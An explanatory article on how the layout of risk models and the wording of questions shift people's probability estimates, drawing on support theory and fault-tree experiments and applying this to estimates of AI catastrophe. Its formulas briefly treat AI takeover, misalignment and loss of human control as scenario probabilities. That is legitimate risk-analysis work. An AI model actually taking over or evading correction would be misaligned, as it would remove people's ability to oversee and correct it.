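# How the structure of a risk model changes the probabilities people give, and what this means for estimates of AI catastrophe

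## What is a risk model, and why might its layout change the numbers?

A risk model is a diagram or formula that links causes to a harm and combines their probabilities into one estimate. Engineers build such models for reactor accidents and failed space missions, and insurers build them for floods. More recently, researchers in a small field have tried to do the same for AI catastrophe, meaning that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

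The probabilities in these AI risk models come mostly from people, who often give different answers when the same event is described differently. Someone may give one probability for a catastrophe as a whole, then imply quite another when a questionnaire divides it into a chain of stages or a list of causes. Psychologists have studied these effects since the 1970s. Writers disagree about how they apply to AI. Some argue that splitting a catastrophe into stages makes estimates too low, and others that lists of pathways and vivid scenarios make them too high.

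Both sides compare direct estimates with decomposition. A direct estimate is a single probability for the whole event. Decomposition means splitting the event into parts, judging the probability of each, and combining them by the rules of probability.

### Fault trees and event trees

The standard diagrams come from nuclear and aerospace engineering. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) name the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. NASA was slower to adopt them. According to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from using quantitative risk analysis until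 after the Challenger accident of 1986.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, a procedure that the NRC's *Fault tree handbook* classes as deductive. The analyst writes the failure at the top, asks what could have produced it, and repeats the question for each answer until the causes are simple enough to assign probabilities to. Gates connect the causes: an AND gate requires every cause below it to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one. For example, a hospital ward loses electricity if the grid fails AND the backup supply fails. The backup supply fails if the generator does not start OR the tank holds too little fuel. The tree therefore contains two minimal cut sets (smallest combinations of causes that produce the failure): a grid failure with a generator that does not start, and a grid failure with too little fuel in the tank.

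An event tree runs the other way, forward from a first event. The NRC's *Event tree* describes a diagram that starts with a challenge to a nuclear plant's operation and branches according to whether each safety system works, until every sequence ends in either safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. For the hospital, the first event is the grid failure. If the generator does not start, the ward goes dark. If it does start, the ward stays lit only if there is enough fuel to last until the grid returns. The tree therefore has three endings, and the ward is dark in two of them.

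Paté-Cornell's *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984) distinguishes the two diagrams by purpose, although analysts sometimes treat them as equivalent. In its account, fault trees show relationships among events and are best for finding and simplifying failure scenarios. Event trees show sequences linked by conditional probabilities and, at least in theory, handle time and order better. Many studies use both, with an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree for each safety system along it.

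Both kinds of tree can at least be drawn for AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch a fault tree whose top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The causes below it include convincing synthetic media, failed human oversight and targeted delivery. Their event tree starts with the release of an AI model that can devise sophisticated phishing schemes. It branches on whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether critical infrastructure is compromised. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

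### How the probabilities combine

Along a single path, the arithmetic is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule holds for any three events, independent or not, as long as each factor after the first is conditional on everything before it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI version from earlier work: the probability of a harmful scenario equals the probability that a capability exists, times the probability of misuse given that it exists, times the probability of harm given misuse.

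Analysts can easily forget to condition each probability on the earlier events in a path. Suppose the hospital's generator fails to start on 4% of ordinary test days. If the storms that bring down the grid also flood the generator room, the failure rate during outages may be 20%, and an analyst who multiplies by 4% would then understate the probability of that path by a factor of five. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. The number of pairs to check for dependence grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten.

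Alternatives need different rules. If two events are exclusive, so that at most one can happen, their probabilities add:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

If the events are independent and can happen together, the analyst multiplies the chances that each does not happen and subtracts the product from one:

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

Adding would count the overlap twice. Two independent pathways at 60% each would add up to an impossible 120%; the correct figure is 84%.

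Suppose the grid fails in a given year with probability 10%, the generator fails to start in 4% of outages, and the tank is short of fuel in 5% of outages, independently of the generator. The fault tree gives 0.10 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.95) = 0.0088. The event tree adds the probabilities of the two endings in which the hospital loses power, 0.10 × 0.04 and 0.10 × 0.96 × 0.05, and also gives 0.0088, or 0.88% a year.

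*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains an AI tree of the same shape, where "p(doom)" is the informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the probability that AI then takes over. The last two terms cover the ways a takeover can end in doom. Humanity escapes doom after a takeover only if the AI is both well aligned with human interests and corrigible (open to correction). The formula multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the results because the two paths are mutually exclusive.

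Most disputes about AI estimates concern two simpler layouts. In a conjunctive model, the outcome requires every listed stage to occur. The analyst multiplies the stages' conditional probabilities, so each added stage with a probability below 100% lowers the result. In a disjunctive model, any one of several listed pathways is enough, so adding a pathway raises the result if it could lead to the outcome when the others don't.

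### Where the numbers for AI come from

An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way because the catastrophe has not happened. Jackson and colleagues add that the precursor events that might stand in for it are poorly documented. Tests of AI systems fill only part of the gap, since a benchmark score shows that a capability exists but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Touzet and colleagues regard realistic test environments as intractable. Modellers therefore turn to elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from people, usually specialists or practised forecasters. Murray and colleagues, for example, adapt the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise. The engineering tradition has long combined sparse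 records with expert judgment, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) counts this among its strengths. However, a reactor model can draw on well-understood components, whereas an AI catastrophe model may consist entirely of judgment, so any habit that distorts judgment also distorts the result.

### One event, one probability

The two hospital trees agreed because they described the same event with consistent inputs. Probability theory assigns probabilities to events, not to their descriptions, so two descriptions of the same event should receive the same probability. This norm is called description invariance. For example, if a catastrophe can happen in exactly three mutually exclusive ways, the probability of "a catastrophe" must equal the sum of the probabilities of the three. People's answers do not reliably follow this norm, and Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory*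 (1994) starts from the premise that different descriptions of one event can lead to different judgments.

A longer description sometimes teaches a judge something, such as a route to disaster they had not considered. Changing their estimate is then ordinary learning and doesn't break the norm. A judge breaks the norm only when the two descriptions refer to the same event, the judge is in a position to see that they do, and the judge still gives different answers.

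A separate kind of failure lies in the model. The diagram may omit pathways, or it may list as required a stage that the harm could skip, and then perfectly consistent answers still combine into a wrong total. Let S stand for "every listed stage occurs", and suppose that the stages together are enough to bring about the catastrophe. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(S) + P(catastrophe without S)

and multiplying the stages yields only the first term. Suppose a forecaster's stages multiply to 2% and her direct estimate is 5%. She has broken no rule if she thinks there is a 3% chance of catastrophe by some other route. If the stages cover every route, the same pair of numbers is a contradiction. An analyst who sees only the 2% and the 5% cannot tell which case applies, and has to ask her what she thinks lies outside the diagram.

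Gaps of this sort are common in work on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a chain from a hazardous AI process, through large-scale spread and failed intervention, to an existential outcome. It warns that some steps may occur together and that a pathway may enter the chain partway along. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies the probabilities of six premises and treats the product as a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could occur without all six being true. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may give only lower bounds, since the scenarios modellers select cover only part of the risk. Model errors can also make an estimate too high, for example when an analyst adds the probabilities of overlapping pathways as though they were mutually exclusive.

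### Names for the distortions

Suppose a respondent gives a 10% probability to an AI catastrophe this century, then gives 6%, 5% and 4% to three mutually exclusive causes that together cover every case. The parts sum to 15%, which is more than the respondent gave the whole. This is called subadditivity. If the parts had summed to only 7%, less than the whole, it would be called superadditivity. Both are inconsistent, because the probability of the whole should equal the sum of the probabilities of its parts, but we can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the 10% or the sum is closer to the truth.

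A partition divides all possibilities into mutually exclusive events. For tomorrow's weather, one partition is "rain" and "no rain", and another is "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain". A person with no information has no reason to favour one event over another. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* states that, traditionally, each of the n events then receives a probability of 1/n. This equal split, called the ignorance prior, gives rain a probability of 1/2 under the first partition and 2/3 under the second.

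Most people know something about rain, and their answers seldom match the equal split exactly. Their probabilities do lean toward it, though, a tendency called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen's *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* offers the tentative explanation that a typical assessor starts from equal probabilities and then adjusts too little for what they know. Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. The number may come from outside. For example, when a questionnaire mentions that earlier respondents gave 5%, later answers drift toward 5%.

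### The same ignorance in five layouts

An extreme case shows how much the layout alone can change a probability. Suppose a person knows nothing about AI, answers 1/2 to every yes/no question, and splits probability equally among the outcomes in any list. Assume also that every layout below correctly describes the same catastrophe, so that any difference comes from how the person answers rather than from a faulty model.

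| Layout | Calculation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One direct yes/no question | 1/2 | 50% |
| Six required stages, each conditional on the earlier ones | (1/2)⁶ = 1/64 | about 1.6% |
| One of four listed outcomes | 1/4 | 25% |
| The four-question tree in *The Economics of p(doom)* | 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16 | about 19% |
| Six independent pathways, any one of them enough | 1 − (1/2)⁶ = 63/64 | about 98.4% |

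The person has the same information in every row, yet the answers range from under 2% to over 98%. A reader who saw only the 1.6% might take it for a considered view that catastrophe is unlikely.

To be consistent with a direct answer of 50%, the person would have to give each of the six required stages about 89%, because 0.89⁶ is roughly 0.5. With six independent pathways, the consistent answer is about 11% for each. Someone who uses 50% to mean "I don't know" would not naturally give either figure. Specialists know something about the individual stages, so their answers should be closer to consistent, but experiments are needed to measure how close.

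## Does describing an event in more detail make it seem more likely?

Often it does, if the detail is a list of ways the event could happen. The main explanation is support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. It gives a formula for how people turn a description into a probability, and several of its predictions have held up in experiments with students, physicians and planners of search-and-rescue operations. Later experiments found that some lists lower the judged probability, which the theory rules out.

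Support theory deals with descriptions that list the ways an event could happen without changing the event itself. For example, "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" covers the same deaths as "death from a natural cause", so the two descriptions should receive the same probability. Adding detail to one story narrows the event. "Death from a heart attack while shovelling snow" covers far fewer deaths, so it should receive a lower probability.

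### How support becomes a probability

In support theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Suppose a passenger knows that either bad weather or a technical fault delayed a flight, but not both, and must judge how likely it is that the weather was to blame. "Bad weather" is then the focal hypothesis, the one being judged, and "a technical fault" is the alternative. Each description brings evidence to the passenger's mind, and the strength of that evidence is the description's support, written s. Support can come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) gives the example of judging whether Jim studies engineering by how well his personality fits the stereotype of an engineering student.

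The judged probability of hypothesis A rather than hypothesis B is A's share of the total support:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also assumes that unpacking a general description, which means replacing it with a list of its components, can raise its support or leave it unchanged, but can't reduce it. This is because a list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make familiar ones more prominent.

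In a hypothetical example, "bad weather" has a support of 20 and "a technical fault" has a support of 30, in arbitrary units. Unpacking them raises the support for bad weather to 30 and for a technical fault to 60.

| How the friend words the two possibilities | Support for weather | Support for fault | Judged probability of weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weather, rather than a technical fault | 20 | 30 | 40% |
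| Fog, ice, a thunderstorm or other bad weather, rather than a technical fault | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Bad weather, rather than a fault in the engines, the landing gear, the electrics or elsewhere | 20 | 60 | 25% |

The passenger has learned nothing about this flight, yet her answers in the last two rows differ by a factor of two. Unpacking the event being judged raises the probability people give it, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

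If the friend asks about the fault instead, the formula gives s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)). The two answers sum to one as long as each description has the same support in both questions. In the top row of the table, the probabilities are 40% for the weather and 60% for the fault.

With more than two possibilities, the answers no longer have to sum to one. Koehler and colleagues use the case of a student who is certain to be majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. A person who judges the probability of economics has to weigh it against "not economics", a vague description that covers the other three subjects. Suppose that this vague description has only a fraction w of the support that the three subjects would have if the person considered each of them separately. Then

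P(economics) = s(economics) / (s(economics) + w × (sum of the supports of the other three))

If each of the four subjects has a support of 10 and w is 1, economics gets 10/40, or 25%, and the four probabilities add up to 100%. If w is one half, economics gets 10/(10 + 15), or 40%. The other three subjects also get 40% each, so the total is 160%. This happens because each subject keeps its full support when it is judged by name, while the combined support of the other three, grouped together, is halved.

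To test the prediction, Koehler and colleagues asked 115 Stanford students and staff to judge the majors of imaginary students from a single course each student had taken. Every participant judged all four majors for each of four courses. The experimenters mixed up the questions and changed the students' names so that participants would not feel obliged to make their four answers add up to 100%. Only 7 of the 115 participants had totals of 100% or less.

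The totals also depended on the evidence. They were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which a separate group of students had rated as closely related to all four majors, than when it was French literature or modern physics. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect: evidence that favours every possibility raises every probability, although the probabilities of an exhaustive set ought to stay at 100% in total. Their explanation is that w shrinks as support for the focal hypothesis grows:

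w = 1 − b × s(focal hypothesis), where b is a positive constant

If b is 0.02 and each major has a support of 10, then w is 0.8 and the four probabilities sum to about 118%. Doubling each major's support to 20 lowers w to 0.6 and raises the sum to about 143%.

*Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) illustrates why this might happen with an imagined election between a popular incumbent and three challengers. Someone judging the incumbent's chances may think about reasons he could lose, such as a scandal, without considering why any particular challenger might win. Someone judging the weakest challenger's chances is more likely to think about each stronger candidate by name. People would then examine the alternatives least carefully when judging the strongest possibility.

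### What physicians did

In the best-known example in *Support Theory*, the probabilities people gave to dying from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to more than the probability they gave to natural causes as a whole. The gap was smaller, but did not disappear, when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* found something similar in people's memories of their own lives. Their estimates of how often specific things had happened to them could add up to more than their estimate for the broader category, even when the specific things made up only part of that category.

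Medical training does not remove the effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old retired farmer with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician judged one outcome, chosen at random from four that covered every possibility:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
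| Survives the stay but dies within one year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Each physician answered only one question, so none contradicted himself. But the four groups differed only by chance, and their averages can't all be right. All four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. The physicians are unlikely to have forgotten the other possibilities, because one who considers whether a patient will live ten years knows the patient might live only five. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the result to attention, which each question drew to one stretch of time and away from the rest.

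In another experiment, reminding may have played a larger part. The researchers told 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The doctors with the long list gave an average total of 69% to the same possibilities, which for them were the three added diagnoses and "none of the above". They gave gastroenteritis 16% on average, compared with 31% on the short list. Both groups were told to make their answers sum to 100%, but the answers still depended on which diagnoses the list named.

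The wording also affected what respondents would do. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students in Toronto the case of a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. One version said that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other named sinusitis along with four more serious conditions. Of the students who saw only sinusitis named, 20% thought a brain scan was worthwhile, compared with 32% of those who saw the longer list.

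### Could the list be a hint?

People reasonably assume that a questioner mentions things for a reason. If a survey names a particular cause of death, a respondent might infer that the cause is not far-fetched, and she would then have good reason to raise her estimate.

Tversky and Koehler tested this explanation by asking people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples who have that many children. The digit was effectively random, so people had no reason to read it as a hint from the experimenter, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

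Redelmeier and colleagues also argue that merely asking about an outcome does not make it seem more likely. They gave the case of the retired farmer to 149 medical students. Half judged the probability that he would survive his stay in hospital, and their average answer was 78%. The other half judged the probability that he would die there, and their average was 21%. If asking about an outcome made it seem more likely, both answers would be too high and their sum would be well above 100%, but it was 99%. The physicians in Tel Aviv also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes for the same patient, so they had little reason to think that being asked about an outcome meant it was likely.

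Redelmeier and colleagues accept that hints may still contribute to the effect, and their tests are most convincing for questions that name a single outcome. A lay reader may learn something from a specialists' list of routes to AI catastrophe, in which case her higher estimate is not a mistake.

### One longer description, or several separate answers?

The experiments so far mix two ways of going into detail. A questionnaire can ask for one probability but describe the event with a list. It can also ask for a separate probability for each item and leave the analyst to add them up. The 1994 version of support theory did not distinguish between the two, because it treated the support of a list as equal to the sum of the supports of its items. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised this in 1997. For "homicide" (H), which an acquaintance (Hₐ) or a stranger (Hₛ) may commit, the revised rule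 is

s(H) ≤ s(Hₐ or Hₛ) ≤ s(Hₐ) + s(Hₛ)

The left-hand inequality covers re-description. People who judge "homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger" as one item find at least as much support for it as for "homicide". The right-hand inequality covers separate judgment. When people assess homicide by an acquaintance and homicide by a stranger one at a time, the support they find for the two adds up to at least as much as they find for the combined item. For AI, a single question about "catastrophe through misuse, loss of control or some other route" re-describes one event, while people filling in a form with a box for each route judge the routes separately.

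Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted that re-description would raise probabilities in three problems but found the effect in only two, as Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) point out in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*. In the homicide problem, respondents judged how likely a death was to be from homicide rather than an accident, and they gave a higher probability when the word "homicide" was followed by "by an acquaintance or by a stranger". In the other problem, about a criminal trial, respondents judged "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more likely than "not a guilty verdict", perhaps because some of those who saw the shorter wording had not thought of a hung jury.

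*Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) measured both effects in the same people, in an experiment on search planning. When someone goes missing in a forest, planners mark out a search area and divide it into segments. They then estimate the probability that the person is in each segment, and the probability that the person is in the "rest of the world", meaning anywhere outside the area. Setting this last probability too low can delay the decision to widen the search. At a search-and-rescue conference, Hill recruited 32 men who were trained in this method and had helped plan about 26 searches on average.

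Hill showed each planner a map and a fictional case about a missing deer hunter. The planners first gave one probability that the hunter was inside the search area and another that he had left it. Half of them then judged five segments inside the area, one at a time, while the other half judged five places where he could have left it. Finally, everyone answered the original questions again.

| | Planners who judged five segments inside the area | Planners who judged five ways out |
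|---|---|---|
| First answer for the whole | 82% that he was inside | 19% that he had left |
| Sum of the five separate answers | 107% | 72% |
| Second answer for the whole | 85% | 22% |

The planners' probabilities for the five ways out added up to nearly four times their first answer for the whole, but when they estimated the whole again, their average answer rose by only about three percentage points. Of the 32 planners, 25 gave parts that summed to more than their first answer, but only 11 then raised their answer for the whole. There was no sign that experience made planners less likely to do so, since eight of the 16 more experienced planners raised their answer, compared with three of the 16 less experienced ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

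The sum of 72% may exaggerate the inconsistency. The planners' totals varied widely, and some planners may have misread the question. Hill asked for the probability that the hunter had left near a given location, but a planner could easily have assumed that he had left and estimated only the probability of that route. Five such answers would add up to about 100%, even if the planner thought the hunter was unlikely to have left. People giving estimates for AI risk models could make the same mistake, since these models often need some probabilities that are conditional on an earlier stage and others that are not.

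The gap between the two effects helps explain why support theory looks stronger in some tests than in others. In the examples of the college majors, the farmer's prognosis and the causes of death, people gave separate numbers for separate parts, and the totals were too high. A single question with a longer description is a weaker test of the theory's predictions, and the contrary evidence comes from questions of this kind.

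### Lists that make an event seem less likely

The effect can reverse when the description lists rarer causes instead of heart disease and cancer. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment in which students judged death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" to be less likely than death from "a natural cause". The longer description still covers every natural death, so support theory implies that students should have judged it at least as likely.

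They looked for the reason in a 2001 experiment, in which 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States judged a series of short cases. One case described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. One group judged how likely it was that she "hates some types of pets", as opposed to loving all pets. For another group, the question included an example that fits the description well: "hates tarantulas or some other types of pets". For yet another, it included an example that fits badly: "hates horses or some other types of pets".

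With no example in the question, the average probability across the cases was 56%. A fitting example left it almost unchanged at 57%, but an ill-fitting one lowered it to 45%. Two more groups of students spent a minute memorising a list of words that included "tarantulas" or "horses" before answering the question without examples. Both groups averaged 55%, so horses lowered the estimate only when the question included them as an example. The results come from only seven cases, because the researchers dropped an eighth in which students disagreed with them about which example fitted better. However, the pattern was the same in both countries.

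*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) confirmed that describing an event in more detail doesn't always make it seem more likely. Listing typical examples had no effect on people's judgments, and listing untypical ones lowered them. For example, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". These results challenged support theory, which Rottenstreich had helped to revise in 1997.

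Their explanation is that people interpret categories narrowly. Someone judging how likely death from "a disease" is thinks mainly of typical fatal diseases such as cancer, so naming cancer would add little. Naming cirrhosis makes her think about cirrhosis instead of cancer, and since fewer people die of cirrhosis, the whole category seems less deadly. The phrase "or any other disease" does little to remind her of the typical ones.

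Support theory cannot explain why adding an example would reduce support, since it assumes that each new example adds support or at worst adds none. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes average the support of the examples instead of adding it. If one example has a support of 12 and another has 2, adding gives 14 but averaging gives 7, which is less than the stronger example had alone. In a 1999 study they cite, participants read about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious single woman. "Linda is a journalist" had more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second statement is true whenever the first is. This did not happen when participants judged the job of a randomly selected American. Hadjichristidis and colleagues infer that people may average when they judge by resemblance and add when they judge by frequency.

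This distinction could matter a good deal for AI catastrophe, because forecasters have no past cases to count and may well judge a scenario by how closely it resembles their idea of a catastrophe. If so, including an odd or weakly supported pathway in a list could lower their overall estimate. No experiment described here tested that directly, and forecasters who think in terms of causes and mechanisms may not average across pathways at all.

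Describing an event in more detail can make it seem less likely. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which this often happened, especially when people could already bring the details to mind easily. They found that the extra detail made the event harder to process, and that people treated this difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable. When people can already think of the details, listing them adds this difficulty without reminding them of anything they would have missed.

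The two-way rule also has exceptions. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (1999), Macchi, Osherson and Krantz reported that under certain conditions the judged probabilities of an exhaustive set of possibilities sum to less than one. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe this as occurring when there were only two possibilities, each with little support. This is a more basic problem for support theory than the lists of rare diseases. Averaging would change how a description gets its support, but the formula would still make two complementary answers sum to one. For the sum to be less than one, either a description must have less support when the question is about it than when it is the alternative, or people must use some other rule. Macchi and colleagues still hold that people judge probability by judging evidence, and they attribute both kinds of inconsistency to differences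 in how people gather evidence for each possibility.

### Which way will a given list push?

*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, a later paper by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, sets out what the narrow-interpretation account predicts when a category is described with examples. Typical examples should leave the judged probability of the category roughly unchanged. Untypical examples should lower it if they have less support than the examples they displace, and raise it if they have more. Experiments by Sloman and colleagues supported each prediction.

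The trial problem fits this account too. A hung jury is a plausible way for a trial to end without a conviction, but few people think of it as typical, so mentioning it raised the estimate. Cirrhosis is an untypical cause of death with weak support, and mentioning it lowered the estimate. The narrow-interpretation account concerns a single judgment of a longer description, so it doesn't apply to the heart disease and cancer example, where the total rose even though both are typical natural causes. That total came from adding separate judgments, each of which compared one cause with a vague remainder.

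The variety of the examples listed also affects how likely an event seems. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai asked Italian participants how likely a randomly chosen businessman was to travel to a European city in the next month. One version of the question named Warsaw, Budapest and Prague, and another named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Both ended with "or some other European city", and the researchers had matched the cities for typicality and support. Across four experiments with 1,115 participants and many categories, lists of diverse examples received higher probabilities overall than lists of similar ones.

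The researchers propose that listing three cities in eastern Europe keeps a reader's attention on that region, whereas listing scattered cities brings more of Europe to mind. A simpler possibility is that some readers of the first list thought the question was only about eastern Europe. To prevent this, they stated the alternative in every question: "as opposed to not travelling to any European city".

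In an early pilot study with 86 participants, the version without examples came out between the other two. For an AI survey, this would mean that listing three variations on one pathway, such as three kinds of cyberattack, could produce a lower estimate for "any AI catastrophe" than listing three unrelated pathways, even if both questions ended with "or some other cause". Leaving the examples out would not avoid the problem, since respondents would then supply their own, probably the most typical ones.

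## What happens when branches of a tree are split, merged or left out?

People usually give a branch more total probability when an analyst splits it in two than when it appears as one. When branches were left out in the best-known experiment, most of their probability went to the other named branches, although it should have gone to the catch-all branch, "all other causes".

Psychologists have two main explanations for why changing the branches changes people's estimates. People may forget causes the tree doesn't show, or they may lean toward giving every listed branch an equal share of the probability, which is called partition dependence. There is good evidence for both, but the tendency toward equal shares cannot alone explain what happens to the catch-all branch.

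### A car that fails to start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a familiar problem, a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. It also listed more specific causes, such as lights left on or corroded battery terminals. A seventh branch, "all other problems", covered everything else.

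*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports a study in which college students imagined 100 trips delayed because the engine would not start. They estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused, and their answers had to add up to 100. Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a pruned tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and another 26 saw a tree that had those three branches but lacked the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. All the students were warned that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

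A student who noticed that the ignition system was missing should have counted ignition faults under "all other problems". Students with the full tree gave 39.0% to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief together, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have given 46.8% to "all other problems", but they gave it 14.0%.

The table compares the actual answers with two standards calculated from the full-tree answers. Under the first, people take full account of the missing causes, so the catch-all gains all of their probability. Under the second, people don't think of the missing causes at all, so the remaining branches, including the catch-all, scale up until they add to 100%.

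| Who answered, and which branches were missing | Catch-all if the missing causes are forgotten | Catch-all in the actual answers | Catch-all if the missing causes are fully counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and other engine problems | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

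The 29 students in the top row answered almost exactly as if cars had no starting or ignition systems. For example, they gave the battery 43.2%, which is also the result of scaling up the 26.4% it received on the full tree.

The mechanics were professionals with about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems slightly harsh, since about 41% of the missing probability reached the mechanics' catch-all, compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. But the groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance, and more than half of the missing probability still didn't reach the mechanics' catch-all.

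Nobody compared these answers with garage records. The 46.8% comes from other students' judgments, so it can show whether the two groups' answers were consistent, but not whether they were accurate. The students who saw the full tree may have overestimated ignition faults. But both groups were judging the same cars, so 14% for "all other problems" was too low if the full-tree group's estimates were right.

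A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failure from any cause to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. The missing branches therefore affected the total as well as the way people divided it. If forecasters respond to AI risk models in the same way, they may also overlook a pathway missing from the diagram when they estimate the total risk directly after studying it. Their direct estimate would then be a poor check on whether the diagram is complete.

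Engineers sometimes leave out important causes. Slovic and colleagues describe the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. A cause that nobody has thought of can only fall under a tree's catch-all branch, and people underestimate the probability of that branch.

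In the 1978 study, Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when they saw it as two separate component branches. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. This is surprising if people simply forget causes they can't see, since extra detail ought to remind them. One difference is that people fill in two numbers for a split branch instead of one. Hill's search planners also gave much higher totals when they answered part by part.

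### Why does the catch-all branch stay so small?

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations.

The first is availability, the tendency to judge something likely if examples come easily to mind. A driver who reads "ignition system" can think of worn spark plugs. If she reads only "all other problems", she has to search her memory without a cue and may find very little.

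Ambiguity is a different problem, because the driver remembers the cause but puts it in another category. A starter motor that won't turn can look like a flat battery. If the tree has no branch for the starting system, she may count it under the battery, and the catch-all then receives too little probability. Categories in AI risk models also overlap. If criminals release an AI system that later escapes their control, one forecaster may count the damage as misuse and another as loss of control.

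If the third explanation, credibility, is right, the low probability people give the catch-all seems sensible. They may assume that whoever drew the tree knew about cars and named all the major causes, which would leave little for "all other problems". This resembles the argument that respondents treat a list as a hint from the questioner.

To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the story that introduced the tree. They separately observed which causes people could generate and how people sorted causes into categories. They found that availability was a broad threat to the validity of likelihood estimates. Ambiguity in the causes or categories made the problem worse whenever the designer could not remove it. Participants had clear expectations about how a credible tree should look, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none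 of the shortfall to credibility.

That result weakens the most charitable reading of the 1978 experiment. But it comes from fault trees, where participants could probably name many of the missing causes if prompted. In AI risk, a forecaster may trust a specialist's list because she can't check it against her own experience.

### Leaning toward equal shares

Availability can only explain an effect if there is something to forget. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found that probabilities also shift when nothing is missing. They compared two questions:

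- What is the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week?
- What is the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday?

Apart from ties, the questions describe the same event. But "Sunday will be hotter" suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't, and an equal split gives Sunday 1/2. Asking which day will be hottest suggests seven, and an equal split gives 1/7. Fox and Rottenstreich found that answers leaned toward whichever equal split the wording suggested. They call the two forms "case" and "class" partitions, but "yes/no wording" and "which-one wording" are easier to remember.

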